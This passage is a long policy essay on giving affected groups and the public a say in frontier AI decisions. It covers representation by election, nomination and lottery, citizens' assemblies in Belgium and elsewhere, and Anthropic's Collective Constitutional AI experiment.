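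Data center developers want secrecy to protect financing terms, engineering designs and the identities of possible tenants (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). But a resident worried about the river needs only the figure for water use, which a secrecy clause in EU law hides. *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces that clause, part of a 2024 regulation, to a draft by Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope. The European Commission denies copying the industry's text word for word (The News, *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*). Thirty-five members of the European Parliament have since asked the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

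For the fifth question, then, a channel should count only if the people who use it can learn of the plan in time to object. By that standard many residents qualify, but the duty to consult them falls on whoever is building the data centre, which is not always a frontier developer.

### Exposed workers and people in the training data

Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI are harder to classify. Losing a profession is a grave harm that retraining only partly repairs, but nobody can predict with much confidence which jobs a particular model will displace. Some of these workers have a union that can bargain with their employer, while a freelance translator has no one to represent them. Since competition alone gives people a very weak claim against a developer, the test should admit only groups of workers that a specific release is likely to harm severely and soon. These groups mostly need advance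 warning.

An even larger group is the people whose writing, code or moderation ended up in training data. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one, including data workers, activists, researchers and developers. One, a volunteer moderator, knew that language models were learning from her forum and felt she could either leave a community she cared about or resign herself to the training. Another had worked as a paid moderator without realising that she was training an AI system. A third stopped labelling images after discovering that they showed border crossings.

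Ajmani and colleagues arrange what these people lacked into three levels, each of which requires the ones below it: being informed, being able to consent, and having some power over the outcome. The sample can't show how common such reluctance is, because it had only twelve people, some recruited through advocacy mailing lists. But the moderator was already informed and it did her no good, which is a reason for caution about relying on information rights.

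For most people in the training data, the harm is close to certain and hard to undo, but small. Someone who posted a few restaurant reviews in 2014 does not need a seat on a consultative body. The case for representation is much stronger for people whose living depends on the work the model learned from, and for volunteer communities that might collapse if their members stopped contributing.

### Children, and people abroad who never use the product

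Children clearly count as an affected group in decisions about how a model behaves with young users. This includes decisions at companies that forbid children to sign up, if children use the product anyway. A chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm can do irreversible damage, and although the chance for any one child may be low, there are many children. They can't vote or easily take a company to court, and a school may have chosen the product for them.

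*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 53% of the world's population has used generative AI. Some of the people who have not are still exposed to its risks. A hospital in Lima that runs Python software could install a malicious package from PyPI even if nobody there had heard of Claude. The harm could be severe, and the hospital has no say over a security test in California.

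Its own government may not be able to help much. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who runs a philanthropic foundation, credits Peru with one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. He says protection is weak in such countries because they depend on technology they can't yet replace, and so lack bargaining power. Only 28 of the 135 countries in the index have built independent oversight bodies.

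When a harm would spread through shared infrastructure, a group close to the danger can often represent a much larger one. For example, warning the maintainers of PyPI, the Python package repository, would protect hospitals everywhere that use Python, so there would be no need to consult each hospital. But one group cannot represent another when their interests differ. If a company decided to stop supporting Quechua, Quechua speakers would have interests that other users do not share.

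### Who applies the test

A company that decides for itself who counts as affected can exclude its critics. Kaminski and Malgieri point out that letting government decide instead takes the choice away from communities, some of which have good reason to distrust the state, but that a broad legal definition leaves the choice to industry.

The law could name a few groups, such as data workers, and let others apply to a regulator, which would have to give reasons for a refusal. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Access Now, two advocacy organisations whose advice Kaminski and Malgieri cite, suggest a short preliminary assessment to find the groups at risk, followed by continued checks for who is missing.

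*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) compares the groups that a policy document names with the people who sat on the drafting body or gave evidence, and calls the difference the standing gap. Any outsider can make this comparison. The paper also distinguishes a duty that binds an institution from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for AI in government directs agencies to notify people who may be affected, but expressly creates no enforceable right. A law that only told developers to "consider translators" would have the same defect, because translators could not enforce it.

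### Election, nomination and lottery

Once a group qualifies as affected, it needs representatives. The three obvious ways to choose them are election by a defined electorate, nomination by existing organisations, and lottery.

Voters can replace elected representatives, which is the clearest form of accountability, but an election requires a list of eligible voters. Such a list exists for employees, which is partly why data workers in Germany could set up works councils at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus. One could also exist for registered maintainers of a code repository. A list of current employees leaves out anyone whose contract ended last month, and a company that influences contracts can influence who is on the list. Low turnout also makes it easier for a small group to capture an election. If 10,000 people may vote and 5% do, 251 votes are enough to win a two-way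 race.

Nomination is faster, because a trade union or patients' association already has staff, knows the subject and can name a representative within a week. That person answers to the organisation's leaders, and to its members only through them. People who never joined are left out, and the organisation's funders may have more influence than the people it speaks for. Kaminski and Malgieri worry that representatives paid by a developer would be less able to contest its plans, and they favour public funding. They also warn against what the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò calls elite capture, in which the most privileged members of a group speak for all of it.

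Research on software to combat human trafficking shows how much nominated representatives can miss. In that field, police want surveillance and arrests, charities want ways to identify victims, and sex workers' organisations want harm reduction and autonomy. *Ask before you Build* (2025) reports that involving survivors directly, and not only through proxies, radically changed the direction of the design. The work was slow because many survivor groups distrusted institutions and had reason to.

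People chosen by lottery aren't accountable in the usual sense, because no voter or organisation can remove them. But none can reward them either, and lobbyists can't cultivate them years in advance. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe has proposed something like jury selection for commissions that oversee government algorithms. A lottery leaves out people who aren't on the register, people who can't take the time off and, by chance, some small groups. Its main weakness is that members who start out knowing little about AI depend on whoever picks the experts and frames the questions. If the developer does both, drawing the names fairly makes little difference.

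### What a lottery of 100 people misses

A random sample can leave out a small group by chance. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and an organiser draws 100 people at random. Each person drawn has a 99% chance of being from outside the group, so the chance of selecting nobody from it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

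A plain lottery of 100 people is therefore reliable for including groups that make up 5% of the population, but poor for groups of 1%. A 1% group has about a 74% chance of getting one person or none, and when it is included, it usually gets only one. Reducing the chance of missing the group entirely to 5% would take a draw of 299 people. With ten separate groups of 1% each, a draw of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including all ten. The maintainers of public code libraries are far fewer than 1% of any country's population, so a general lottery would almost never select one.

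Reserving seats can guarantee a small group a place on a randomly drawn panel. In a country of a million adults, a 1% group has 10,000 members. If the organiser reserves one seat in 100 for them, each member has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being drawn, the same as everyone else. But this puts only one member in the room, and that person may be untypical of the group or too shy to disagree with 99 others.

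Five reserved seats would give the group a real presence. They would also raise each member's chance of being chosen to 1 in 2,000 and lower everyone else's slightly, to about 1 in 10,400, a more than fivefold difference. If five such groups got five seats each, 5% of the population would hold a quarter of the seats. Small groups that nobody thought to list would lose most. A sixth group of 1%, with no reserved seats, would then have about a 45% chance of being left off the body entirely, up from 37%.

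That inequality would be hard to defend in a body that takes binding votes, but it matters less in an advisory body, where five people with a good argument can submit it in writing and the company has to respond. The organiser also needs to know who belongs to the group, which is easy when the group is defined by age or region but nearly impossible when it consists of people whose old blog posts were used to train a model.

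When a decision mainly affects a particular group, it is usually better to choose representatives from within that group, by lot or by election, than to rely on a national lottery to include them. Data workers and code maintainers could elect representatives. Residents near a data centre could use either method, since the electoral roll lists many of them. Nomination suits groups with an organisation whose members can vote out its leaders. A national lottery is best kept for decisions that affect nearly everyone, such as how cautious a model should be, which is roughly how governments have used citizens' assemblies.

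### Children and future people

Parents are the obvious proxies for children, and Kaminski and Malgieri also mention UNICEF. A six-year-old has no real alternative. But a fourteen-year-old may ask a chatbot about something she is hiding from her parents, and she then needs privacy partly from them. Teenagers can speak for themselves if the process is designed for them, so choosing members by lottery through schools, with a children's organisation handling confidential papers, seems better than relying only on parents. Terms would have to be short because the members grow up.

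Future people cannot vote, join organisations or be drawn in a lottery. The Council of Europe guidance sensibly asks assessors to consider cumulative effects on people whom a system may affect later, but an assessment does not give those people a representative. A guardian appointed to speak for them would have nobody to correct her. One guardian might want slower development because of the risk of catastrophe, another might want it faster because of the diseases AI could cure, and both could claim to speak for billions of people. It seems wiser to make the developer publish an assessment of any effect that later generations could not reverse, and to leave the judgement to a public authority.

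### Groups with no organisation

Any scheme that relies on existing organisations favours people who are already organised, and building a new organisation can be slow. Data Workers United, a global network launched in late November 2026, can't yet claim to speak for data workers in general. Its launch event drew more than a hundred people online, one of whom asked how to organise where no community exists yet. A colleague in Venezuela suggested talking to others and collecting information, which is difficult for people whose contracts forbid it. The network plans to spend two years building itself up and has tentatively scheduled a world congress for autumn 2027. Its money comes from a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam (Dachwitz).

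A regulator could appoint a temporary advocate for such a group, with a fixed end date and a duty to help it choose its own representatives. The regulator would also have to pay for people's time. Kaminski and Malgieri found no law that explicitly funds affected groups to take part, and they expect groups to burn out if companies keep asking for opinions and ignoring the answers. A handful of volunteers who maintain a code library could not answer a consultation every week, even if the company took all their advice.

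### Groups that want opposite things

Data centres now provide 60% of the work of one branch of the electricians' union in Columbus, Ohio, according to an apprentice quoted in Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). An electrician may want a data centre built while a neighbour fears what it will do to her water bill, and both are affected by it. Workers' interests also conflict with one another. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, 52% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. A single representative for "workers" would have to speak for both the data worker who needs the next contract and the translator whom that contract may put out of work.

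Kaminski and Malgieri reply that participation should be a dialogue in which people make a decision together, not just a survey of opinions. That may work when the parties can trade. IHRB recommends, with reservations, community benefit agreements, which are enforceable contracts in which a developer promises things like local jobs and environmental protection. The electrician and the neighbour might each get something from such an agreement. How much they get depends on their bargaining power, and a developer could settle with the union and leave the neighbours out.

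When there is nothing to trade, pressure to agree tends to help the group with more staff and patience. It is safer to let each group submit its own opinion and require the company to answer each one, so that the company has to say openly whose interests it put first.

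## Using a citizens' assembly

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But poll respondents don't have to say how long a slowdown should last or what they would give up for it. A citizens' assembly gives people chosen by lottery several days to work through such questions. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues for using the method on AI, and Belgium tried this in 2024.

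### How the Belgian panel worked

Belgium's foreign ministry convened its panel on AI during the country's six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union. Much of what follows comes from the presidency's official report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

The convener first writes the question. The ministry asked how the panel saw the further development of AI in Europe, what the risks and opportunities were, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

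The next step is a lottery with two stages. In January 2024 a research company drew 16,200 names from a commercial database of three million residents and sent each person a letter. Belgium has nearly twelve million people, so most had no chance of being invited. About 7% of those invited, 1,170 people, volunteered. The organisers then drew 60 of the volunteers to roughly match set targets for characteristics such as region, language, age, sex and education. This second stage, called stratification, corrects for differences that the organisers can measure, but not for whatever made 7% of people volunteer when the rest didn't.

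People on low incomes volunteer less often, so the organisers sent half the letters to people in less favourable circumstances. Even so, 47% of the members had studied beyond secondary school, against a target of 41%. The organisers also reserved about a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25.

Each member received €320 for three weekends in Brussels, or about €53 a day. Parents also received childcare, and anyone living more than 100 kilometres away received a hotel room. All 60 members turned up, and only three dropped out.

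On the first weekend, the members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, in fields from medicine to defence, and asked experts questions. On the second, they split into small groups, each with a professional facilitator, and rotated between themes they had chosen. Interpreters let everyone speak their own language. On the third weekend, new experts criticised the drafts, and the members revised them and voted on each message. Almost all the votes were nearly unanimous, though one man abstained because he felt he had barely been able to take part in the debate.

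The panel produced nine "key messages", including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that humans should make the final decisions in medicine and war. It presented them to politicians, companies and a charitable foundation on May 25, four and a half months after the letters went out.

The ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, said the panel's vision would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government, but it was hard for either to act on it. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by one of the firms that ran the panel, explains that the members produced a vision of what is desirable instead of a list of recommendations. A recommendation gives officials something specific to accept or reject, but they can agree with a vision without doing anything. The EU's institutions had also settled the text of the AI Act in December 2023, two months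 before the panel's first weekend, so it was too late to do much when the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* announced that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the Act.

The assembly affected its members' views more than it affected policy. Over the three weekends, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, but the speakers may also have been mostly enthusiastic about AI. Without a second panel that heard different speakers, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

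### Other assemblies, and a forum open to everyone

Universities have also convened assemblies on AI. *AI, good servant, bad master*, from the EPFL AI Center, describes one in French-speaking Switzerland. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Its members met for four full days. They were heavy users of AI but had serious worries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

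*Gen(Z)AI*, by Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, describes a Canadian assembly in which 100 people aged 17 to 23 took part in person in four cities over seven months, and thousands more joined online. They had a day of online teaching before they deliberated. The organisers turned the results into policy proposals on AI and online harms and published them in April 2026. The proposals are more specific than a vision, but ministers don't have to reply to a research centre's report.

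The Global Citizens' Assembly of 2026 dealt with food and climate, so it is useful here only as a test of the format. *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes an assembly of 105 members who were to meet online in 14 three-hour sessions between January and March, grouped by time zone. That is 42 hours of discussion, with one member for about every 78 million people.

California instead opened a discussion of AI to every resident in May 2026, through its Engaged California programme, rather than selecting participants by lottery. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes drew the most support: making AI companies answer for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The governor's office said the results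 would help guide policy and add to a framework that includes the state's transparency law for frontier AI.

An open forum lets a translator or a code maintainer who has something to say take part, whereas a lottery that draws 60 people would almost certainly miss them both. But people with strong feelings are more likely to take part in an open forum, as are members of any organisation that asks them to. So the three themes show what the participants cared about, and a typical Californian might rank things differently.

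One participant in California wanted the state to compel companies to "open up their black box". None of these exercises had the power to do that. The Belgian members could question the speakers who had agreed to come, but the official account of the method describes no way for them to demand documents from a developer. A university cannot give an assembly that power, and an online forum has no obvious person to receive confidential files. To examine a company's plans, an assembly would need either a law requiring disclosure or the company's consent, and with consent alone the company would choose what to show.

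### An assembly as a witness

In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a more ambitious assembly. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, had just agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI. But a lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the same may happen to a country. The race between labs and the race between countries are connected, because American companies and officials use the fear of losing to China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

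Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as many people would call it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other side does. The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's, in which a party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and chases a hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

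Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose a lab values the possible outcomes like this:

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **The lab races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability the lab assigns to its rival pacing itself. Pacing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pacing is better when *p* is above two thirds. A lab that is 50% confident that its rival will pace itself will race, even though it would prefer that both slowed down. If its confidence rises to 80%, it will slow down without anyone forcing it to.

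If the 3 is changed to a 5, the lab would rather lead alone than share a safe pace. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at any probability. The lab races even if it is certain that its rival won't, so reassurance can't change its choice.

Much depends on how governments value a lead. Hendrix reports that President Trump, rejecting calls for a slowdown in September, told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests he would value a lead at 5. Landemore and Tang would answer that a temporary lead is worth less than it seems if it might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. They may be right, but someone would have to persuade the White House of that before any assembly could help.

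Landemore and Tang argue that if the game is a stag hunt, the players need a way to verify that others are keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness they all believe. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to let in could verify this, but the labs engage them, so a rival government has little reason to believe them. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

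A citizens' assembly would help if the worry is that the evaluators are too friendly with the companies, but less so if the worry is that they didn't see enough. Members can't read training logs, so they would have to hear the evaluators' evidence and decide whether to believe it, and redactions would limit them at least as much as they limit METR. Members would also need protection from their own governments, since someone from a country that jails dissidents may not feel free to report that the country's leading lab is cheating.

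### A global consultation through chatbots

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out a plan for deciding what AI is for. She would prefer assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading to a global one, but she fears there may not be time, so she proposes three tiers that run at different speeds.

The first tier would take months. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI, what it should never do, and who should govern it. ChatGPT alone had more than a billion monthly users by June 2026, so the companies can reach more people than any government. AI models would then condense the answers into a draft global constitution for AI. The draft could show where regions disagree. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators, and correct it. In the third, local and national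 assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly with the power to ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the global assembly.

No court would enforce the assembly's result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments routinely break but campaigners can cite against them. She also expects countries that refuse to take part to face consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research.

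Landemore acknowledges several problems with the first tier. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity. The models that summarise their answers are also biased. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent. And if one company's model writes the draft, nobody outside the company can check how it turned the answers into the text. Landemore suggests having several models debate each other and keep a record of the positions they adopt and abandon, though she accepts that a few labs would still control them all.

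She responds to the charge that the sample is unfair by arguing that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of starting again. A flawed text can improve, but women in many of those countries waited a century or more, and people who benefit from a first draft tend to defend it. The people left out of this draft would include the groups that the test in the last section was designed to find, such as hospital patients in countries where few people use chatbots.

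Public authorities could skip the first tier and begin with the second. This would take some months longer, but the companies would no longer ask the questions, collect the answers and write the summary of a consultation about themselves.

### A council that chooses constitutions

Landemore relies on reputation to make companies comply. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, would use money. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 Americans, chosen at random to be representative of the country. It would work as follows:

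1. Members serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. Experts from government and industry write the briefing, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably vet it.
2. Frontier developers and research organisations submit model constitutions. Members of the public can submit one as well if they collect 100,000 signatures.
3. The agency checks the submissions for gaps and undue risks, but does not choose among them.
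4. The council picks three.
5. A developer that wants federal contracts must train the models it offers on one of the three.
6. The choices stand for two years, unless the agency calls the council back because AI has changed too much. The next council can keep, amend or replace them.

Choosing between finished constitutions is a sensible job for people without technical training because it is easier than writing one. A constitution also contains few secrets, so the council could do much of its work without seeing confidential files. It would still depend on the agency to tell it how models trained on each constitution behave.

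The proposal is also the only one of the three under which a company would lose something by ignoring the public. The loss may be small, though, because Frazier's plan allows a developer to train one model for the government and sell a different one to everybody else. He expects big customers to prefer models that meet the federal standard, and some probably would, but their preference might not affect the model a teenager uses in a free chatbot. Each leading developer might also submit the constitution it already uses, and the council might pick three of those. The only change then would be that the companies could say the public approved.

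The council would decide only what is in the constitution, so it would have no role in decisions about a hacking test, a release date or an incident.

### Whoever pays chooses the experts

The best evidence on how sponsors steer assemblies comes from Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended every session of the Belgian panel. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that the panel built support for existing EU policy, which technology companies had lobbied hard to shape. They say the same of a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds. The Commission had asked 150 people how to develop "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which assumes that Europe needs them.

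Petit and Oleart observed that the organisers of the Belgian assembly gave no opening briefing because they did not want to impose a framework on the members. The members therefore formed their first shared picture of AI from product demonstrations and a reading list that included a book by the president of Microsoft. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and Petit and Oleart found no trade unions or critical digital rights groups among them. The official report's list of members shows that a Microsoft employee sat on the oversight committee.

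Other interventions were more direct. When a participant remarked that speakers kept mentioning AI in the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of it, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else. The organisers also changed the choice of experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion, after the early sessions turned out more critical of AI than they had expected.

That last detail is quite damaging, and it makes the rise in members' trust look less like learning. Yet the panel was not simply captured. Its final text calls monopolies in AI development unsustainable in the long run and suggests that developers should need permission before using artists' work. A technology company's lobbyists would be unlikely to write either. Petit and Oleart could also observe only the French-speaking working groups, and they acknowledge that their account is partly interpretation.

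Defenders of assemblies can fairly reply that these are faults in one design. A law could prevent the sponsor from setting the question, let critics and companies nominate equal numbers of experts, and allow members to call their own witnesses. Courts use similar rules to prevent one side from choosing all the evidence. These rules would make an assembly slower and more expensive, but without them a company or ministry that pays for one can easily get roughly the answer it wanted, perhaps without meaning to.

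### Six days in Brussels and two years in Washington

The Belgian panel took four and a half months from the first letter to the final ceremony. A frontier developer can announce, release and replace a model in that time. If a company gave two weeks' notice of a security test, the organizers of an assembly to discuss it would still be sending invitations when the test ended. The members who learned about that test would no longer be meeting by the time the company planned its next one.

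The obvious remedy is a permanent body. The Edinburgh Futures Institute has published a recommendation that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, and Frazier's council would always have 100 members in office. The Citizens' Track, a campaign backed by groups including Missions Publiques and the Global Citizens' Assembly, aims to make assemblies part of international AI governance. In July 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance, and in September it held workshops on a toolkit that local communities could use to run their own assemblies.

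If members of a permanent assembly serve for two years, lobbyists have time to cultivate them. Few people with jobs and children can spare much of their time for that long, so more of them will refuse, and those who accept will be less typical of the public. Replacing a third of the members every few months would help with both problems, although some members would always be new and catching up.

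Even a permanent assembly is too slow to respond to an emergency, but it could set some limits beforehand, such as how serious an incident must be before a company has to suspend a model. Officials would then apply those limits during an emergency.

### A cross-section may contain nobody affected

Petit and Oleart criticize the Belgian panel for never discussing data workers, most of whom live in poorer countries. The panel could miss the subject without anyone suppressing it, because its members were 60 people living in Belgium, and probably none of them had done data work.

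A representative sample is meant to resemble the whole population, so it gives no extra weight to a group with more at stake. Organisers can address this by selecting participants from the group itself, if it has a list of members. The Canadian assembly did something similar with young people because they are "among the most exposed to and affected by AI systems", according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI Presents Policy Recommendations for AI and Online Harms Governance in Canada* (2026).

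An assembly can also invite affected people as witnesses. This costs less than giving them seats, and hearing ten data workers describe their week might well move the members. But witnesses answer the questions they are asked and leave before the members decide what to recommend.

### People who are already organised

Another criticism applies even to a well-run assembly. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects that proposals for democratic AI centre on lotteries and deliberation. It would start instead from "contentious publics", meaning groups of people who want something and organise to get it. It accepts that enthusiasts for assemblies are sincere, but argues that they overlook most of how democracy works.

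On this view, people usually work out their political interests over years in unions, churches, parties and patients' associations, rather than alone or among strangers. Because these groups last, they can strike a bargain and hold the other side to it later. A group that loses has a reason to accept the result, since it expects another chance. An assembly that meets for six days and disbands can't do any of this. Petit and Oleart make a similar point, and cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that assemblies require everybody else to defer blindly to a few people chosen at random. A union of translators could reasonably ask why it should accept the release of a model because 60 randomly chosen people had considered it over three weekends.

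The development of the formula for allocating donated kidneys in the United States is an example of the alternative. Doctors and scientists dominated the argument at first, but had to include patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of what was fair. David G. Robinson, who wrote a book about the episode, found that they took ten years to reach a compromise most of them could accept.

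That is a problem if the subject is a model due out next month. Organised groups also leave out people who never joined them, whereas a lottery can reach a night-shift cleaner who would never go to a union meeting. Critics tend to say little about this advantage.

A citizens' assembly can work alongside organised groups. Unions and patients' groups could nominate some of its experts, dispute its conclusions afterwards, and campaign for its recommendations, which need someone to pursue them once the assembly is over. The Belgian panel ended its introduction by asking politicians to follow up its work and said it had high hopes that they would. A trade union that wanted the same thing would have gone back to them within weeks to check on progress.

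## Using public input on model behaviour

The Belgian panel could only ask politicians to act on its messages, but a developer that asks people how its model should behave can use their answers directly in training. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans.

### How votes became a constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses principles from a model constitution, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." For each prompt in a training set, a grader model compares two possible responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the model in training learns to produce more responses like it. Anthropic's employees put together the 58 principles used in 2023 without involving the public, with help from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points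 out that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers used in an older training method.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input to AI, studied what the public would choose. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants also needed some familiarity with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic statements.

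Participants used Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After casting 30 votes, a participant could add statements for others to vote on. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person. (The published average of 34 per person seems to be the number of votes per statement.) Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything the training could not achieve, which left 275 statements.

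The researchers then needed a rule for selecting statements. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two. Each statement's score, called its group-aware consensus, was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. Suppose one group contains four fifths of the participants, and 98% of them agree with a statement that only 60% of the smaller group agree with. About 90% of all participants agree with it, but its score is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 0.59. The cutoff turned out to be 0.723, so the statement would be excluded. A statement equally popular in both groups needed just over 85% support in each.

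*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this a kind of majority rule. That is slightly overstated, since the formula let either group block a statement, but it is true for any minority too small to form its own group. If ten participants were translators, all in a group of 500, their unanimous opposition would lower that group's agreement by two percentage points.

### What the public wanted

The researchers worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, and merged these into 75 principles. About half the concepts overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's text put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. A few entries are hard to interpret, such as the one favouring the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

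Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes the full text of both the public's constitution and the company's own. Anthropic's version had four principles about not offending or harming people from non-Western or poorer countries, while none of the public's 75 principles singles these people out. This is unsurprising, since every participant was an American adult, but on this point the company's text arguably served affected groups abroad better.

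The most contested statements were excluded, including one that AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues took the high level of agreement as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. The agreement may also reflect the choice of statements, since hardly anyone objects to a respectful chatbot. Participants also judged each statement separately, so they didn't have to say what the model should do when honesty and kindness conflict.

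### Training two models

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the model with the public's constitution and 72.4% for the one with Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful, and judged the model with Anthropic's constitution very slightly more harmless. It scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to being judged more harmless in about 53% of comparisons.

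The clearest difference was in social bias. One benchmark uses questions that the model doesn't have enough information to answer, to test whether it falls back on stereotypes. The public's model did so less in all nine categories, including age and religion, and especially for disability. In conversation, when the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other refused to answer.

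However, a representative sample of voters did not produce a politically representative model. Both models' answers to opinion surveys were closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'. The public's model matched every political group slightly less closely than the other model did, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

None of these tests measured whether a model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle. So the experiment showed that a publicly written text can change a model without making it less capable, but not that the model does what the public asked.

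### The choices the researchers kept

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a blog post about the experiment, lists the decisions made by the researchers rather than the participants. The researchers defined "the public" as American adults and had a survey company recruit them. They wrote 21 opening statements as examples, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's own principles. The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which submissions to remove. Researchers from both organisations then merged similar statements, which stopped a popular idea from counting several times, and reworded the remaining statements as instructions. They also set the cutoff and chose the tests.

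Some technical choices may have mattered as much as the wording. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models, which it now thinks was probably a mistake, since a principle about accessibility has little effect if hardly any prompts raise the subject. Early versions of the models answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. This was a decision about how cautious a model should be, and no participant knew about it.

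The moderators also removed some demands that a company could have considered. One participant wanted the AI to report illegal activity, and another wanted to keep it away from people with criminal records. These demands concerned what the product should do and who should get it, but the exercise covered only how a chatbot should answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover a developer's organisational or governance decisions, and worry that their work could distract from those decisions.

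In a memo for policymakers that December, Anthropic said the method increases both transparency and accountability. The transparency claim is fair, because anyone can compare the two texts. The accountability is harder to see, since the participants had no way to hold Anthropic to the result. The experiment's one documented effect on a model in public use is a principle on respect for disability rights, which Anthropic said it had added when it released Claude 3 in 2024.

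### OpenAI asks about risks, then about answers

OpenAI began with a subject closer to the decisions that a consultation right would cover. In June 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a survey asking 1,000 Americans to rank the AI risks that concerned them most. Andresen (2023) reports in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* that the ranking would inform OpenAI's model evaluations and its criteria for release. The participants did not design the evaluations themselves. Divya Siddarth, who co-founded the project, said that "you can't go to folks" and ask them to do that. Andresen does not name any criterion that OpenAI had changed by September 2023.

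Through a 2023 grant programme, OpenAI also paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme and would like to extend such exercises to the whole world, complains that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. The grants produced methods that OpenAI would still have had to apply to a model.

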